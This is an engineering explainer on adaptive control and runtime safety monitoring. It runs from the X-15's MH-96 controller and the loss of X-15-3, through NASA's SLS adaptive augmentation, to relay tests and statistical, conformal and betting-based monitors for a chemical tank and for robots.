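One of the first adaptive controllers to fly, on the American X-15 rocket plane, was designed to raise its gain to the edge of instability. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. In a flight of about 12 minutes, the plane could reach 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against. A fixed gain high enough for thin air would be too high at lower altitudes. Engineers could have stored a schedule of gains for different conditions, but they would have needed to know the aircraft's aerodynamics in advance.

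The MH-96 controller, which Honeywell built and only the third X-15 carried, found its gain in flight. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, it compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. The gain rose until the control loop began to oscillate, then adjusted to keep the oscillation small. The aim was to stay at what engineers called the critical gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstructed the rule as

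$$y=|G_f\,\delta|-k_{set},$$

where δ is the controller's output, *G*_f is a filter that passes only frequencies at which instability was likely and *k*_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive *y* lowers the gain and a negative *y* raises it.

The MH-96 flew 65 times between December 1961 and November 1967. It coped with changes to the aircraft, including a half-inch coating on only one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. It also damped the aircraft's motion earlier during re-entry than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. NASA considered the aircraft with the MH-96 superior for flights out of the atmosphere. Pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally at lower altitudes.

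The method assumes that a loop without visible oscillation is stable, which wasn't always true. The X-15's control linkages had some slack, so small oscillations did not get through them. During re-entry, the control surfaces regained their effectiveness as the air thickened, but the gain stayed at its maximum because no oscillation brought it down. A disturbance large enough to take up the slack then set off violent shaking. The engineers reduced this problem by slowing the servos and making the gain fall faster. Electrical noise and turbulence caused the opposite problem, because the gain changer treated them as instability and lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. According to NASA, the system operated away from its critical gain most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing.

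Large commands caused the most dangerous error. They could drive the electronic signal to its limit, which hid the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to measure. The gain then rose past the critical value. The surfaces were also moving as fast as they could, so they lagged behind their commands, which made the loop less stable. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a large pitch command could use up all their available movement. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

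Like the adaptive MH-96, the X-15's earlier stability system could oscillate. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports that it had a limit cycle, mainly in roll, at high air pressure. A person could select a lower gain on that system, whereas the MH-96 set its gain automatically.

### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

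Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events to the second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, and Adams switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. When he rocked the wings for an experiment, he exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift to the right. Two minutes after the arcing began, he took direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. The evidence suggests that he read the instrument as if it were in its normal mode and forgot the required step of switching off the MH-96.

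Ground controllers had their own signs of trouble but told the pilot he was in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

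Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, put more of the blame on the adaptive system. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and entered a spin, and a limit cycle in the gains kept it from reducing its pitch. They conclude that the gains, though adaptive, were inadequate for the changed aircraft. When they simulated the same fault with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft recovered. That controller also changes its gains with flight conditions and allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move.

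The later NASA analyses attribute less of what happened before the spin to the adaptive system. Barshi and colleagues argue that the electrical disturbance triggered the accident, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, stress that the electrical, control and instrument failures also affected the pilot's decisions. A later NASA article, *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, adds that the attitude instrument did not show which mode it was in. It treats the limit cycle as a fault that had seemed harmless by itself but became fatal in combination with others.

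The accounts agree that the limit cycle prevented recovery from the dive, but they differ on how the spin began. The NASA analyses have better evidence on this point, because Barshi and colleagues show telemetry that includes the MH-96's gains, while Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript. Dydek and colleagues also assumed the 80% loss, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They claim that their controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely. One simulated fault is not enough to support that, particularly since the actuator model they describe limits how far the surfaces move but not how fast.

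The NASA accounts also differ slightly on why the aircraft broke up. The 1971 report says that the loss of damping let the aircraft's motions after the spin continue until they exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillating surfaces themselves. In both accounts, the controller could no longer measure stability but kept full control of the surfaces, and only an overloaded pilot could disconnect it. A supervisor could have reduced this risk by returning the gain to a low fixed value whenever the surfaces had been moving at their maximum speed for more than a moment. The tank needs a similar rule for when the valve is fully open, fully closed or moving at its rate limit.

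### Adaptive augmentation on the Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for the Artemis lunar missions, has an adaptive gain that descends from the MH-96 but works on the opposite principle. Its main controller is a PID loop with gains that engineers scheduled before the flight. The adaptive part multiplies this controller's command by a factor *k*, which is normally 1 and should change only when something unexpected happens.

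Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, published the original design. They split the factor into a fixed minimum and an adaptive part, *k* = *k*₀ + *k*ₐ, and adjusted the adaptive part by

$$\dot k_a=\Big(\frac{k_{\max}-k_a}{k_{\max}}\Big)a\,e_r^2-\alpha\,k_a\,y_s-\beta(k-1).$$

Here *e*ᵣ is the error relative to a reference model, *y*ₛ measures fast oscillation, and *a*, α and β are constants. The first bracket shrinks to zero as *k*ₐ approaches its maximum, so the gain grows more slowly as it nears that limit.

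The version that flew on the first mission, Artemis I, is simpler. With its output filter approximated as first-order and its limits left out, the law is

$$\frac1c\,\frac{dk}{dt}=K_e\,y_e-K_s\,y_s-(k-1).$$

The term *K*ₑ*y*ₑ raises the gain when the rocket does not follow the reference model. A filter removes any large constant error, which would otherwise hold the gain at its maximum.

The term *K*ₛ*y*ₛ lowers the gain when the steering command contains fast oscillation, which usually comes from bending, sloshing fuel or actuators at their limits. The 2012 design isolates the fast part of the command with a filter, squares the result so that it is always positive, and smooths it with a second filter. NASA calls this the spectral damper.

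The term −(*k* − 1) is leakage, which pulls the gain *k* back towards 1. The constant *c* sets the speed, and the gain covers 63% of the distance to its new value in a time of 1/*c*.

If the error term is 0.3 and the oscillation term is 0.6, the gain stops changing when 0.3 − 0.6 − (*k* − 1) = 0, so it settles at 0.7. The controller then reacts 30% less strongly than its designers planned. If 1/*c* were 2 seconds, the gain would fall from 1 to about 0.81 in the first 2 seconds. If the error term is 1.4 and there is no oscillation, the gain would settle at 2.4, but an upper bound limits it to 2.0.

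The flown version applies the bounds before the filter that produces *k*, so a large error cannot build up an excess that must decay before the gain can fall. The designers chose a second-order filter over a first-order one, partly because fast adaptation could make the gain oscillate when it was driven to its limits.

The early design kept *k* between 0.5 and 2.0, so it could at most halve or double the gain. In decibels (dB), calculated as 20 log₁₀ *k*, these limits are about −6 and +6 dB. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) gives the same bounds. The 2023 account of the Artemis I version describes an upper and a lower limit but does not give their values.

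The 6 dB comes from a common design requirement that a rocket's loop gain can double or halve before the loop becomes unstable. A rocket with exactly this margin would be on the edge of instability at *k* = 2, so the bounds ensure stability only if the model's margin is right. Orr and VanZwieten would let designers set the maximum slightly above the model's stability limit, because a damaged rocket might need the extra gain. With a maximum that high, safety depends on the spectral damper reducing the gain in time.

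### Evidence from simulation and flight

Dydek (2007) points out in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that the usual gain and phase margins do not apply to adaptive control, because they assume a linear loop. Ordinary simulations with random variations in about 450 parameters were not much help either, because the fixed part of the SLS controller handled nearly all of the variations and left the adaptive part with little to do.

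VanZwieten and colleagues combined several partial methods in the 2017 assessment. A stability proof covered the error term and the leakage, but only after changes to the design, and it did not cover the spectral damper. The team also calculated how much a time-varying gain could change before the undamaged rocket became unstable, and used the result to check the bounds.

They also raised or lowered the fixed gain in a detailed simulation until the rocket lost stability. The adaptive part added an average of 5 dB of margin, close to the 6 dB that its bounds allow. This benefit fell to as little as 2.8 dB during planned test signals, when the adaptive part was deliberately made less sensitive. The adaptive part also reduced the tolerance for delay by about 5° of phase, against a design guideline of 30°. An adaptive gain can therefore make a loop more tolerant of errors in the modelled gain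 but slightly less tolerant of errors in the modelled delay.

The team simulated 48 more cases to stress the controller. In one case without adaptation, bending and control reinforced each other, and the steering actuators moved so much that they reached their breaking point. With adaptation on, the gain fell and the actuators survived, although they exceeded their specified limit near the end.

The flight trials used an F/A-18 fighter whose software made it respond like the much slower rocket. In 2013 it flew 95 trajectories resembling an SLS launch, covering normal conditions and severe failures. Some trials also tested how the adaptive gain interacted with manual steering.

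The most convincing trial used a real vibration of the aircraft. In *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*, VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues first measured how the fuselage bent at around 9.5 cycles a second. They then added a filter and a delay that amplified this vibration in the control loop until it became unstable. In theory, the loop was 3.3 dB past the stability limit, so *k* had to fall below about 0.68 to restore stability. The adaptive controller suppressed the vibration in flight, which shows that the spectral damper works on a physical structure and not only in a simulator. But the engineers had chosen an instability within the controller's 6 dB range, and a strong enough one would have exceeded that range.

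Artemis I flew without a crew on 16 November 2022, with the adaptive part active until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the gains stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw between about 110 and 130 seconds, when the thrust of the two boosters was falling unevenly. The team had expected this response, which stayed within the range of their simulations. The roll gain was more active than predicted, which the team traced to friction in the engine mountings that the standard model had left out. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a healthy rocket, but it provides little evidence about whether the adaptive part can rescue a failing one, because nothing went wrong that required a rescue.

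### Measuring a gain limit with a relay test

NASA took its bounds from a detailed model of the rocket. Engineers without a model can measure the gain limit with a relay test, which deliberately makes the plant oscillate but keeps the oscillation small. They run the test once, under chosen conditions, with the fallback ready. The MH-96 also used oscillation to find the edge of instability, but it did so continuously and in flight.

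The engineers let the tank's temperature settle at 75 °C with the valve at 35%. They then replace the controller with a program that sets the valve to 45% whenever the temperature is above 75 °C and to 25% whenever it is below. The delay makes the temperature overshoot each time, and after a few cycles the swings become regular. The engineers measure the amplitude *a* of these swings, which is half the difference between peak and trough.

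The valve's movement is a square wave of height *d*, here 10 points. The main sine wave within it has an amplitude of 4*d*/π. The relay therefore acts on the temperature like a proportional controller with a gain of 4*d*/(π*a*). Since the oscillation neither grows nor dies out, this is approximately the gain at which the loop is on the edge of instability, the ultimate gain:

$$K_u=\frac{4d}{\pi a}.$$

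If the temperature swings by ±2 °C, *K*ᵤ is 40/(2π), or about 6.4 points per degree. A gain of half that, 3.2, leaves a margin of 6 dB. The gain of 4 used in the earlier examples would leave only 4 dB.

An adaptive factor has to fit inside this margin. If the PID loop has a gain of 3.2 and the factor can reach 2.0, the total gain can reach 6.4, which leaves no margin. To keep 6 dB at the highest setting, the engineers would have to lower the loop's gain to 1.6 or keep the factor from exceeding 1. They might also accept a smaller margin. For example, a gain of 3.2 with a maximum factor of 1.4 leaves 3 dB.

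A sensor error of 0.5 °C in the measured amplitude could put *K*ᵤ anywhere between 5.1 and 8.5, so the engineers should average several cycles. They must also turn off the tank's rate limit of 5 points per reading during the test, because the valve would otherwise take 40 seconds to move from 25 to 45%, which would distort the result.

The formula is also only approximate because it ignores all but the main sine wave in the square wave. For a plant that keeps accumulating heat after a delay, it gives a limit about 19% too low, which is safe. For a plant that responds almost at once after a long delay, the limit can be up to 27% too high. If the tank behaved this way, its true limit would be 5.0, and a gain of 3.2 would leave a gain margin of 3.9 dB instead of 6 dB. A sensible check is to change the target slightly with the new gain in place; if the temperature keeps ringing for many cycles,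 the gain is too high.

The result holds only near the test conditions, which were swings of 2 °C around 75 °C with that day's feed and coolant. At full feed the same relay might produce swings of ±3 °C, which would lower *K*ᵤ to 4.2 and the gain with a 6 dB margin to 2.1. The engineers can repeat the test with different feeds and coolant temperatures and use the lowest result. They can't safely run it at 90 °C, where the reaction is faster and the valve has a different effect, so they should not rely on a gain limit measured at 75 °C in an emergency. The fallback avoids this problem because it opens the valve fully at the switching point, which doesn't depend on a gain.

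A relay test also doesn't measure how low the gain can safely go. Suppose each extra degree makes the reaction release as much extra heat as one more point of valve opening can remove. A loop with a gain below 1 then cannot stop a rise in temperature. With a normal gain of 1.6, an adaptive factor of 0.5 would lower the total gain to 0.8, so the factor needs a lower bound above 0.63. Many rockets have the same problem because they are aerodynamically unstable and tip over if the controller reacts too weakly. Engineers can look for the tank's lower limit by reducing the gain in small steps at 75 °C and checking after each step that the temperature still returns to its target.

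## Monitors that detect a failing controller

Suppose the tank's cooling valve starts to stick, and the temperature swings between 71 and 79 °C every few minutes. No command or gain exceeds its limit, so detecting the problem requires a monitor that tracks readings over time. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a monitor for robots as a function that turns the observations and actions so far into a single score. The score should separate failures from successes reliably and early. These aims conflict, because waiting for more evidence makes an alarm more reliable but delays it.

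### Three different questions

A monitor can check whether the plant is near a limit, whether the controller is performing worse than expected, or whether its inputs are unlike its training data. Each of these conditions can occur without the others. If the coolant pump fails, the tank approaches its limit even though the controller is responding as well as possible. If the valve sticks, performance can drop while the temperature stays normal. If a new supplier's material arrives, the measurements may look unfamiliar while the controller still works well.

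The response should differ too. A tank near its limit needs the fallback immediately, but an unfamiliar input at 75 °C might justify only tighter valve limits and a message to the operator.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers often confuse unfamiliar inputs with errors. In their experiments on image datasets, ranking monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for detecting errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the two for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They also distinguish both from operation outside the conditions the designers specified.

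Using several monitors can help because one may catch problems that another misses. In simulated robot assembly tasks, *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) found that a novelty detector picked up unfamiliar states that had not yet led to failure, while a failure detector caught small errors at critical moments that the novelty detector could miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that combining a check for inconsistent actions with a check on task progress led to earlier and more reliable intervention than either check alone.

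### A method for each question

A monitor can estimate the time left before the tank reaches its limit by dividing the remaining degrees by the current rate of rise. At 84 °C and a rise of 1.5 °C a minute, the tank would reach 95 °C in 7 minutes 20 seconds. The 7 °C margin worked out earlier for the fallback corresponds to 4 minutes 40 seconds at that rate, so there is still time. At 3 °C a minute, only 3 minutes 40 seconds remain, which is too little.

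For performance, engineers can use the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a statistical method from the 1950s that adds up small deviations until they become significant:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

Here *e*ₜ is the latest error, ν is its normal average and *k* is an allowance for harmless variation. Suppose the tank's temperature is normally an average of 1 °C from its target, the allowance is 0.5 °C and the alarm threshold is 10. If the average error grows to 3 °C, the sum rises by 1.5 per reading and the alarm comes after seven readings. If it grows only to 2 °C, the alarm takes 20 readings. A single error of 6 °C adds 4.5 to the sum, and the next nine normal readings bring it back down. The method needs records of good performance under similar conditions, but no plant model.

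Novelty is harder to define. One measure, the Mahalanobis distance, compares a set of measurements *x* with the average μ of the training data, allowing for how the measurements usually vary together:

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The matrix Σ describes that variation, and the small term λ*I* keeps the calculation stable. In the tank, a higher temperature usually goes with a wider valve opening. Suppose the temperature averages 75 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the valve opening averages 35% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Ignoring λ, a temperature of 79 °C with the valve at 45% scores 4.3, while 79 °C with the valve at 25% scores 26.6. The second score is higher because the combination is unusual, even though neither 79 °C nor 25% is unusual by itself.

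The other common measure is disagreement among an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train separately to make the same prediction. With *M* networks and predictions *ŝ*ₘ, the score is

$$z=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat s_m-\bar s)^2,$$

where *s̄* is the average prediction. Five networks might predict 78.0, 78.1, 77.9, 78.0 and 78.0 °C for the next minute in normal operation, a score of 0.004. In a hot tank that none of them met in training, they might predict 88, 91, 93, 89 and 94 °C, a score of 5.2. The chiller controller described earlier used disagreement of this kind to avoid risky actions.

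This works only if the networks differ where they lack data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that the score involves no direct comparison with the training inputs, so networks that have learned nearly the same function can agree on a wrong answer. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), networks of a common type all continued in a straight line in the same direction outside their training range, so they barely disagreed although their error was large. Engineers can test for this by withholding part of the data, such as all readings above 80 °C, training the ensemble on the rest, and checking whether disagreement rises on the withheld readings.

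*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, including these three, on a controller for a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of injected anomaly. Several detectors accurately identified corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime. Delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to actions were difficult to detect. The difficulty with delays is worrying for process control, because an extra delay can make a feedback loop unstable while every measurement looks normal.

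### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A disagreement score of 5.2 isn't a probability, so engineers still have to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction does this by ranking a new score among old ones. If the new score *X* and *n* earlier scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and there are no ties, then

$$P(X\le X_{(k)})=\frac{k}{n+1},$$

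where *X*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest earlier score. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) uses this result to predict where pedestrians will walk.

For the tank, engineers could record the highest disagreement score on each of 99 fault-free days and set the threshold at the largest of these scores. A new fault-free day would then have a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, regardless of how good the networks are. Using one score per day also avoids treating neighbouring readings as separate evidence.

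Exchangeability is a strong assumption, however. If the 99 days run from January to April, a day in August is not exchangeable with them. Retraining the controller also breaks the assumption, because the new policy takes the tank to different states. The 1% is also an average over all conditions, so the chance could be 10% on the hottest tenth of days and zero on the others.

The calculation above limits false alarms but not missed faults. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses scores from past failures to limit the proportion of failures that a warning system misses. The limit held in tests on a driver alert system and a robot gripper, with data from only tens of failures. The tank's records contain perhaps five cooling faults. If engineers set the threshold at the lowest score among those five, the chance of missing the next fault is up to one in six.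 Lowering that limit to 5% would take 19 faults, and engineers would not want that many on a running plant.

### False alarms add up

A monitor that takes a reading every 10 seconds makes 8,640 checks a day. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises about nine false alarms a day, or more than 3,000 a year. With five or six real cooling faults a year, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be genuine, and operators would soon stop responding.

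Waiting for three alarms in a row would make false alarms rarer, but probably not as rare as if successive checks were independent, because a tank that is slightly unusual now will probably still be slightly unusual in 10 seconds. With independent checks, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the tank would have a false alarm about once in 300 years.

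Suppose that after one false alarm, the next check also gives one with probability 0.8. False alarms then come in runs that average five checks, so nine a day form about 1.7 runs. Of these runs, 64% last at least three checks, so the rule still leaves about 1.1 false alarms a day. It removes only about a third of the runs and delays every real alarm by 20 seconds.

*Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care study in which delaying the alarm by 14 seconds halved false alarms and delaying it by 19 seconds cut alarms by 67%. These reductions are useful but far smaller than the millionfold reduction in the independence calculation.

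The same problem arises in other fields. *The False Alarms induced by Gaussian Noise in Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2022) recommends counting each cluster of threshold crossings as one false alarm. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), which studies monitors for cyberattacks on control systems, traces errors in predicted false-alarm rates to correlation between successive readings. It instead simulates a long period without attacks and measures the false-alarm rate at each threshold. Engineers without a simulator can replay several months of fault-free records. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) sets the CUSUM threshold according to the desired false-alarm rate, but raising the threshold also delays the detection of real faults. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) found that strong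 positive correlation worsened both false alarms and detection delays.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

Repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce an alarm. Anytime-valid monitoring allows for this in advance. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each reading that something is wrong. The payouts are such that, if nothing is wrong, no bet has a positive expected gain, whatever the earlier readings were. The gambler can never go into debt. If *M*ₜ is the money after *t* readings, then in a healthy plant

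$$P\big(M_t\text{ ever reaches }1/\alpha\big)\le\alpha.$$

This result is called Ville's inequality. For α = 5% the threshold is 20. If the gambler reached 20 with probability *p* and stopped there, the average outcome would be at least 20*p*. The average cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so *p* is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore check *M*ₜ after every reading and act as soon as it reaches 20, without correcting for the number of checks.

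For the tank, suppose engineers have a formula that predicts the next temperature and, in a healthy plant, predicts too low at most half the time. The bet multiplies *M* by 1.5 when the prediction is too low and by 0.5 otherwise. Eight low predictions in a row raise *M* from 1 to 25.6 and trigger an alarm after 80 seconds.

The readings don't have to be independent, but the chance that a prediction is too low must be no more than half after any sequence of earlier readings. If one low prediction makes another more likely, the gambler can profit even when the plant is healthy, and the guarantee fails. The prediction must therefore account for the information in the recent readings.

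A fixed bet also slows detection after a long quiet period. After 20 quiet minutes with equal numbers of wins and losses, *M* has shrunk to about 0.00000003, and it then takes 50 low predictions in a row, instead of eight, to raise an alarm. Practical methods bet little or nothing until recent readings look suspicious.

The guarantee covers one run of the monitor. If engineers reset *M* to 1 every midnight with α = 5%, they should allow for up to 18 days a year with a false alarm. To keep the risk to 5% for the whole year, they would need a daily threshold of 7,300. The alarm in the example would then need 22 low predictions, which take 3 minutes 40 seconds, even when *M* starts from 1.

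### Auditing a learned safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply this kind of betting to a barrier certificate. This is a function *B* of the plant's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and does not rise on average from one step to the next:

$$E\big[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t\big]\le B(x_t).$$

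By the gambler's argument, a plant that starts at *B* = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe set. But if a neural network learned *B* from data, the condition may be false in places, or become false when the plant changes. Cao and colleagues bet against it:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\big(1+\lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)]\big).$$

The bet size λₜ grows when *B* has recently been rising and is zero when *B* has been falling. λₜ never exceeds 1/*B*(*x*ₜ), which keeps *M* from going negative. For example, if *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.15 with λₜ = 8, *M* grows by 40%. The calculation needs the measured states and the function *B*, but no equations for the plant.

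They tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm that opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a bottle on a rack. A large pretrained network chose the movements from images and instructions. For each task, they trained *B* on 20 fault-free runs plus some constructed unsafe states. They then ran 30 fault-free trials and 180 with one of six faults, such as a command rotated by 90° or a steady push on the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around the workspace. After an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

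The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs and in none of the fault-free ones. Stopping at the alarm cut the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. It also reduced the number of faulty runs that completed the task from 12 to 10. This drop was small mainly because the faults themselves prevented most of these runs from completing the task.

Of the 43 faulty runs without an alarm, 15 involved a gentle push that never moved the arm out of the box. In other, more serious misses, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence for an alarm could build up. With the stronger push, seven runs were unsafe but only six had no alarm, so the arm left the box in at least one run despite an alarm.

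These results come from what Cao and colleagues call an impatient boundary, which starts below 1/α and rises to it during the run. It catches faults sooner but weakens the guarantee. With α = 10%, the limit on false alarms becomes about 27%. They repeated the test with the standard boundary and with a patient one, which starts higher:

| Boundary | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs with stopping | Tasks completed |
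|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 27% | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Standard (1/α) | 10% | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Patient | 10% | 63 | 65 | 12 |

The setting with the best safety result therefore had the weakest guarantee. No setting produced a false alarm in the 30 fault-free runs, but a true false-alarm rate of almost 10% could still produce none in so few runs. The monitor also received 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including the objects' positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

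An alarm means that the certificate has become doubtful, but the system may still be safe. In another simulation, the team added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid but never pushed the system out of its safe set. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs. An engineer might still want to know that the certificate is in doubt, but stopping the plant each time would be expensive.

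### Warning a humanoid robot before it falls

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate whether a fallback can still succeed. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, walks under one policy and has a separate balancing policy as its fallback. They started the balancing policy from many simulated states, including difficult ones that a second program found by pushing the robot. They then trained a network on the outcomes to score how likely the robot was to return to a steady upright posture within 3 seconds.

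The score is least reliable in states unlike those in training. The team therefore trained a second network to reproduce the first one's scores on the training data. A large difference between the two networks' scores indicates an unfamiliar state. The supervisor switches to the balancing policy if the score is worse than a set threshold or the difference is too large. In a deliberately difficult test with long pushes, about 94% of the states that the first network classified as recoverable were recoverable.

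They then simulated walking with a single push on the pelvis, torso or foot, running 4,096 trials for each maximum push length. They also tested a degraded walking policy, with heavy sensor noise and periods without readings.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 2.98% | 2.59% | 9.2% |
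| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.01% | 10.55% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.75% | 20.75% | 94.8% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in undisturbed walking, which is impressive, particularly since a version with a simpler training method triggered in more than 86% of harmless states. For the healthy walker, though, the benefit is modest. Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every eventual fall, yet with the strongest pushes almost three-quarters as many falls happened with it as without it. The weak point seems to be what the balancing policy could do in the time left rather than detection. If the monitor also switched in every trial that would otherwise have ended in a fall, about 40% of its switches were unnecessary.

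With the degraded walker, the supervisor reduced falls much more, but it took over in more than 90% of trials. The robot therefore mostly stood still, which is safer than walking badly but doesn't complete its task. All these rates come from simulation. The monitor also ran on a real G1, but only as a demonstration.

### Comparing the warning with the time the fallback needs

Under the strongest pushes, the humanoid's torso hit the ground on average 0.58 seconds after the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence. Recovery usually has more time than this, because the robot switches to the balancing policy at a much lower threshold. Feng and colleagues say that successful recoveries typically take well under the 3 seconds allowed. A high-confidence warning predicts that balancing will fail, so the 0.58 seconds are useful for a different fallback, such as bending the knees or protecting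 the head. The robot's controller runs 50 times a second, which gives it about 29 steps for this. The shortest warnings matter most when choosing such a fallback, and an average doesn't show them.

In the tank, slower detection leaves the fallback less margin. Suppose a fault starts at 80 °C and the tank warms 1.5 °C a minute. The betting monitor with a threshold of 20 raises an alarm after 80 seconds, at 82 °C, and the temperature peaks at no more than 89 °C. With a threshold of 7,300, it raises the alarm at 85.5 °C, and the peak could reach 92.5 °C. The simple rule at 86 °C would have acted only 20 seconds later, so a monitor this cautious adds almost nothing. If the fixed bet had first lost most of its money in a quiet period, the alarm would come at 92.5 °C, long after the simple rule had acted.

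Engineers should therefore measure a monitor's delay in the same way as the valve's, by replaying recorded faults and timing the alarm. A slow monitor can still be useful for problems that develop over hours, such as deposits on the cooling surfaces, but it can't replace the switching point.

### Sensor faults that mislead the controller and the monitor

All these methods fail together if they depend on the same false reading. Suppose the tank's thermometer starts to read 6 °C too low. The learned controller holds the reading at 75 °C, so the tank is really at 81 °C. The limit, performance and novelty monitors raise no alarm, because the reading is well below the 95 °C limit, the control error appears small, and the temperature is in a familiar range. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its networks receive the same input. If a cooling fault follows, the supervisor switches at a reading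 of 86 °C, when the tank is really at 92 °C, and the temperature can peak at 98.5 °C, above the limit.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) notes that even an ideal monitor can misjudge risk, because it has access only to sensor readings and not to the true state. The paper proposes monitors that deliberately overestimate risk when there is uncertainty about how the system behaves. This helps with known kinds of noise, but a monitor needs other information to detect that a plausible reading is false.

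The same issue applies to Feng and colleagues' degraded walker. They don't say whether the monitor received the walking policy's corrupted readings or clean ones. If it received clean ones, the fall rates show how well the monitor handles a controller acting on corrupted readings, but not how well it copes with a broken sensor.

A second thermometer is the most direct protection. If a working thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C, a difference of more than 1 °C means at least one is faulty. Two readings aren't enough to identify which, so the supervisor should use the higher one until someone has checked both thermometers. With three thermometers, it can use the middle reading, provided no more than one is faulty. The thermometers should also have separate wiring and sit in different places, since a layer of deposits around a shared mounting would make them all read low.

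Some faults can be detected from a single sensor's readings. A stuck thermometer repeats exactly the same value, while a working one normally shows a little noise. Slow drift can't be detected this way, but other measurements may reveal it. Engineers can use past records to predict the tank temperature from the feed, the coolant flow and the coolant's inlet and outlet temperatures, without using the thermometer's readings as inputs. A tank that is really at 81 °C should warm the coolant more than one at 75 °C. The prediction may be accurate only to 2 or 3 °C, but that is enough to reveal an error of 6 °C.

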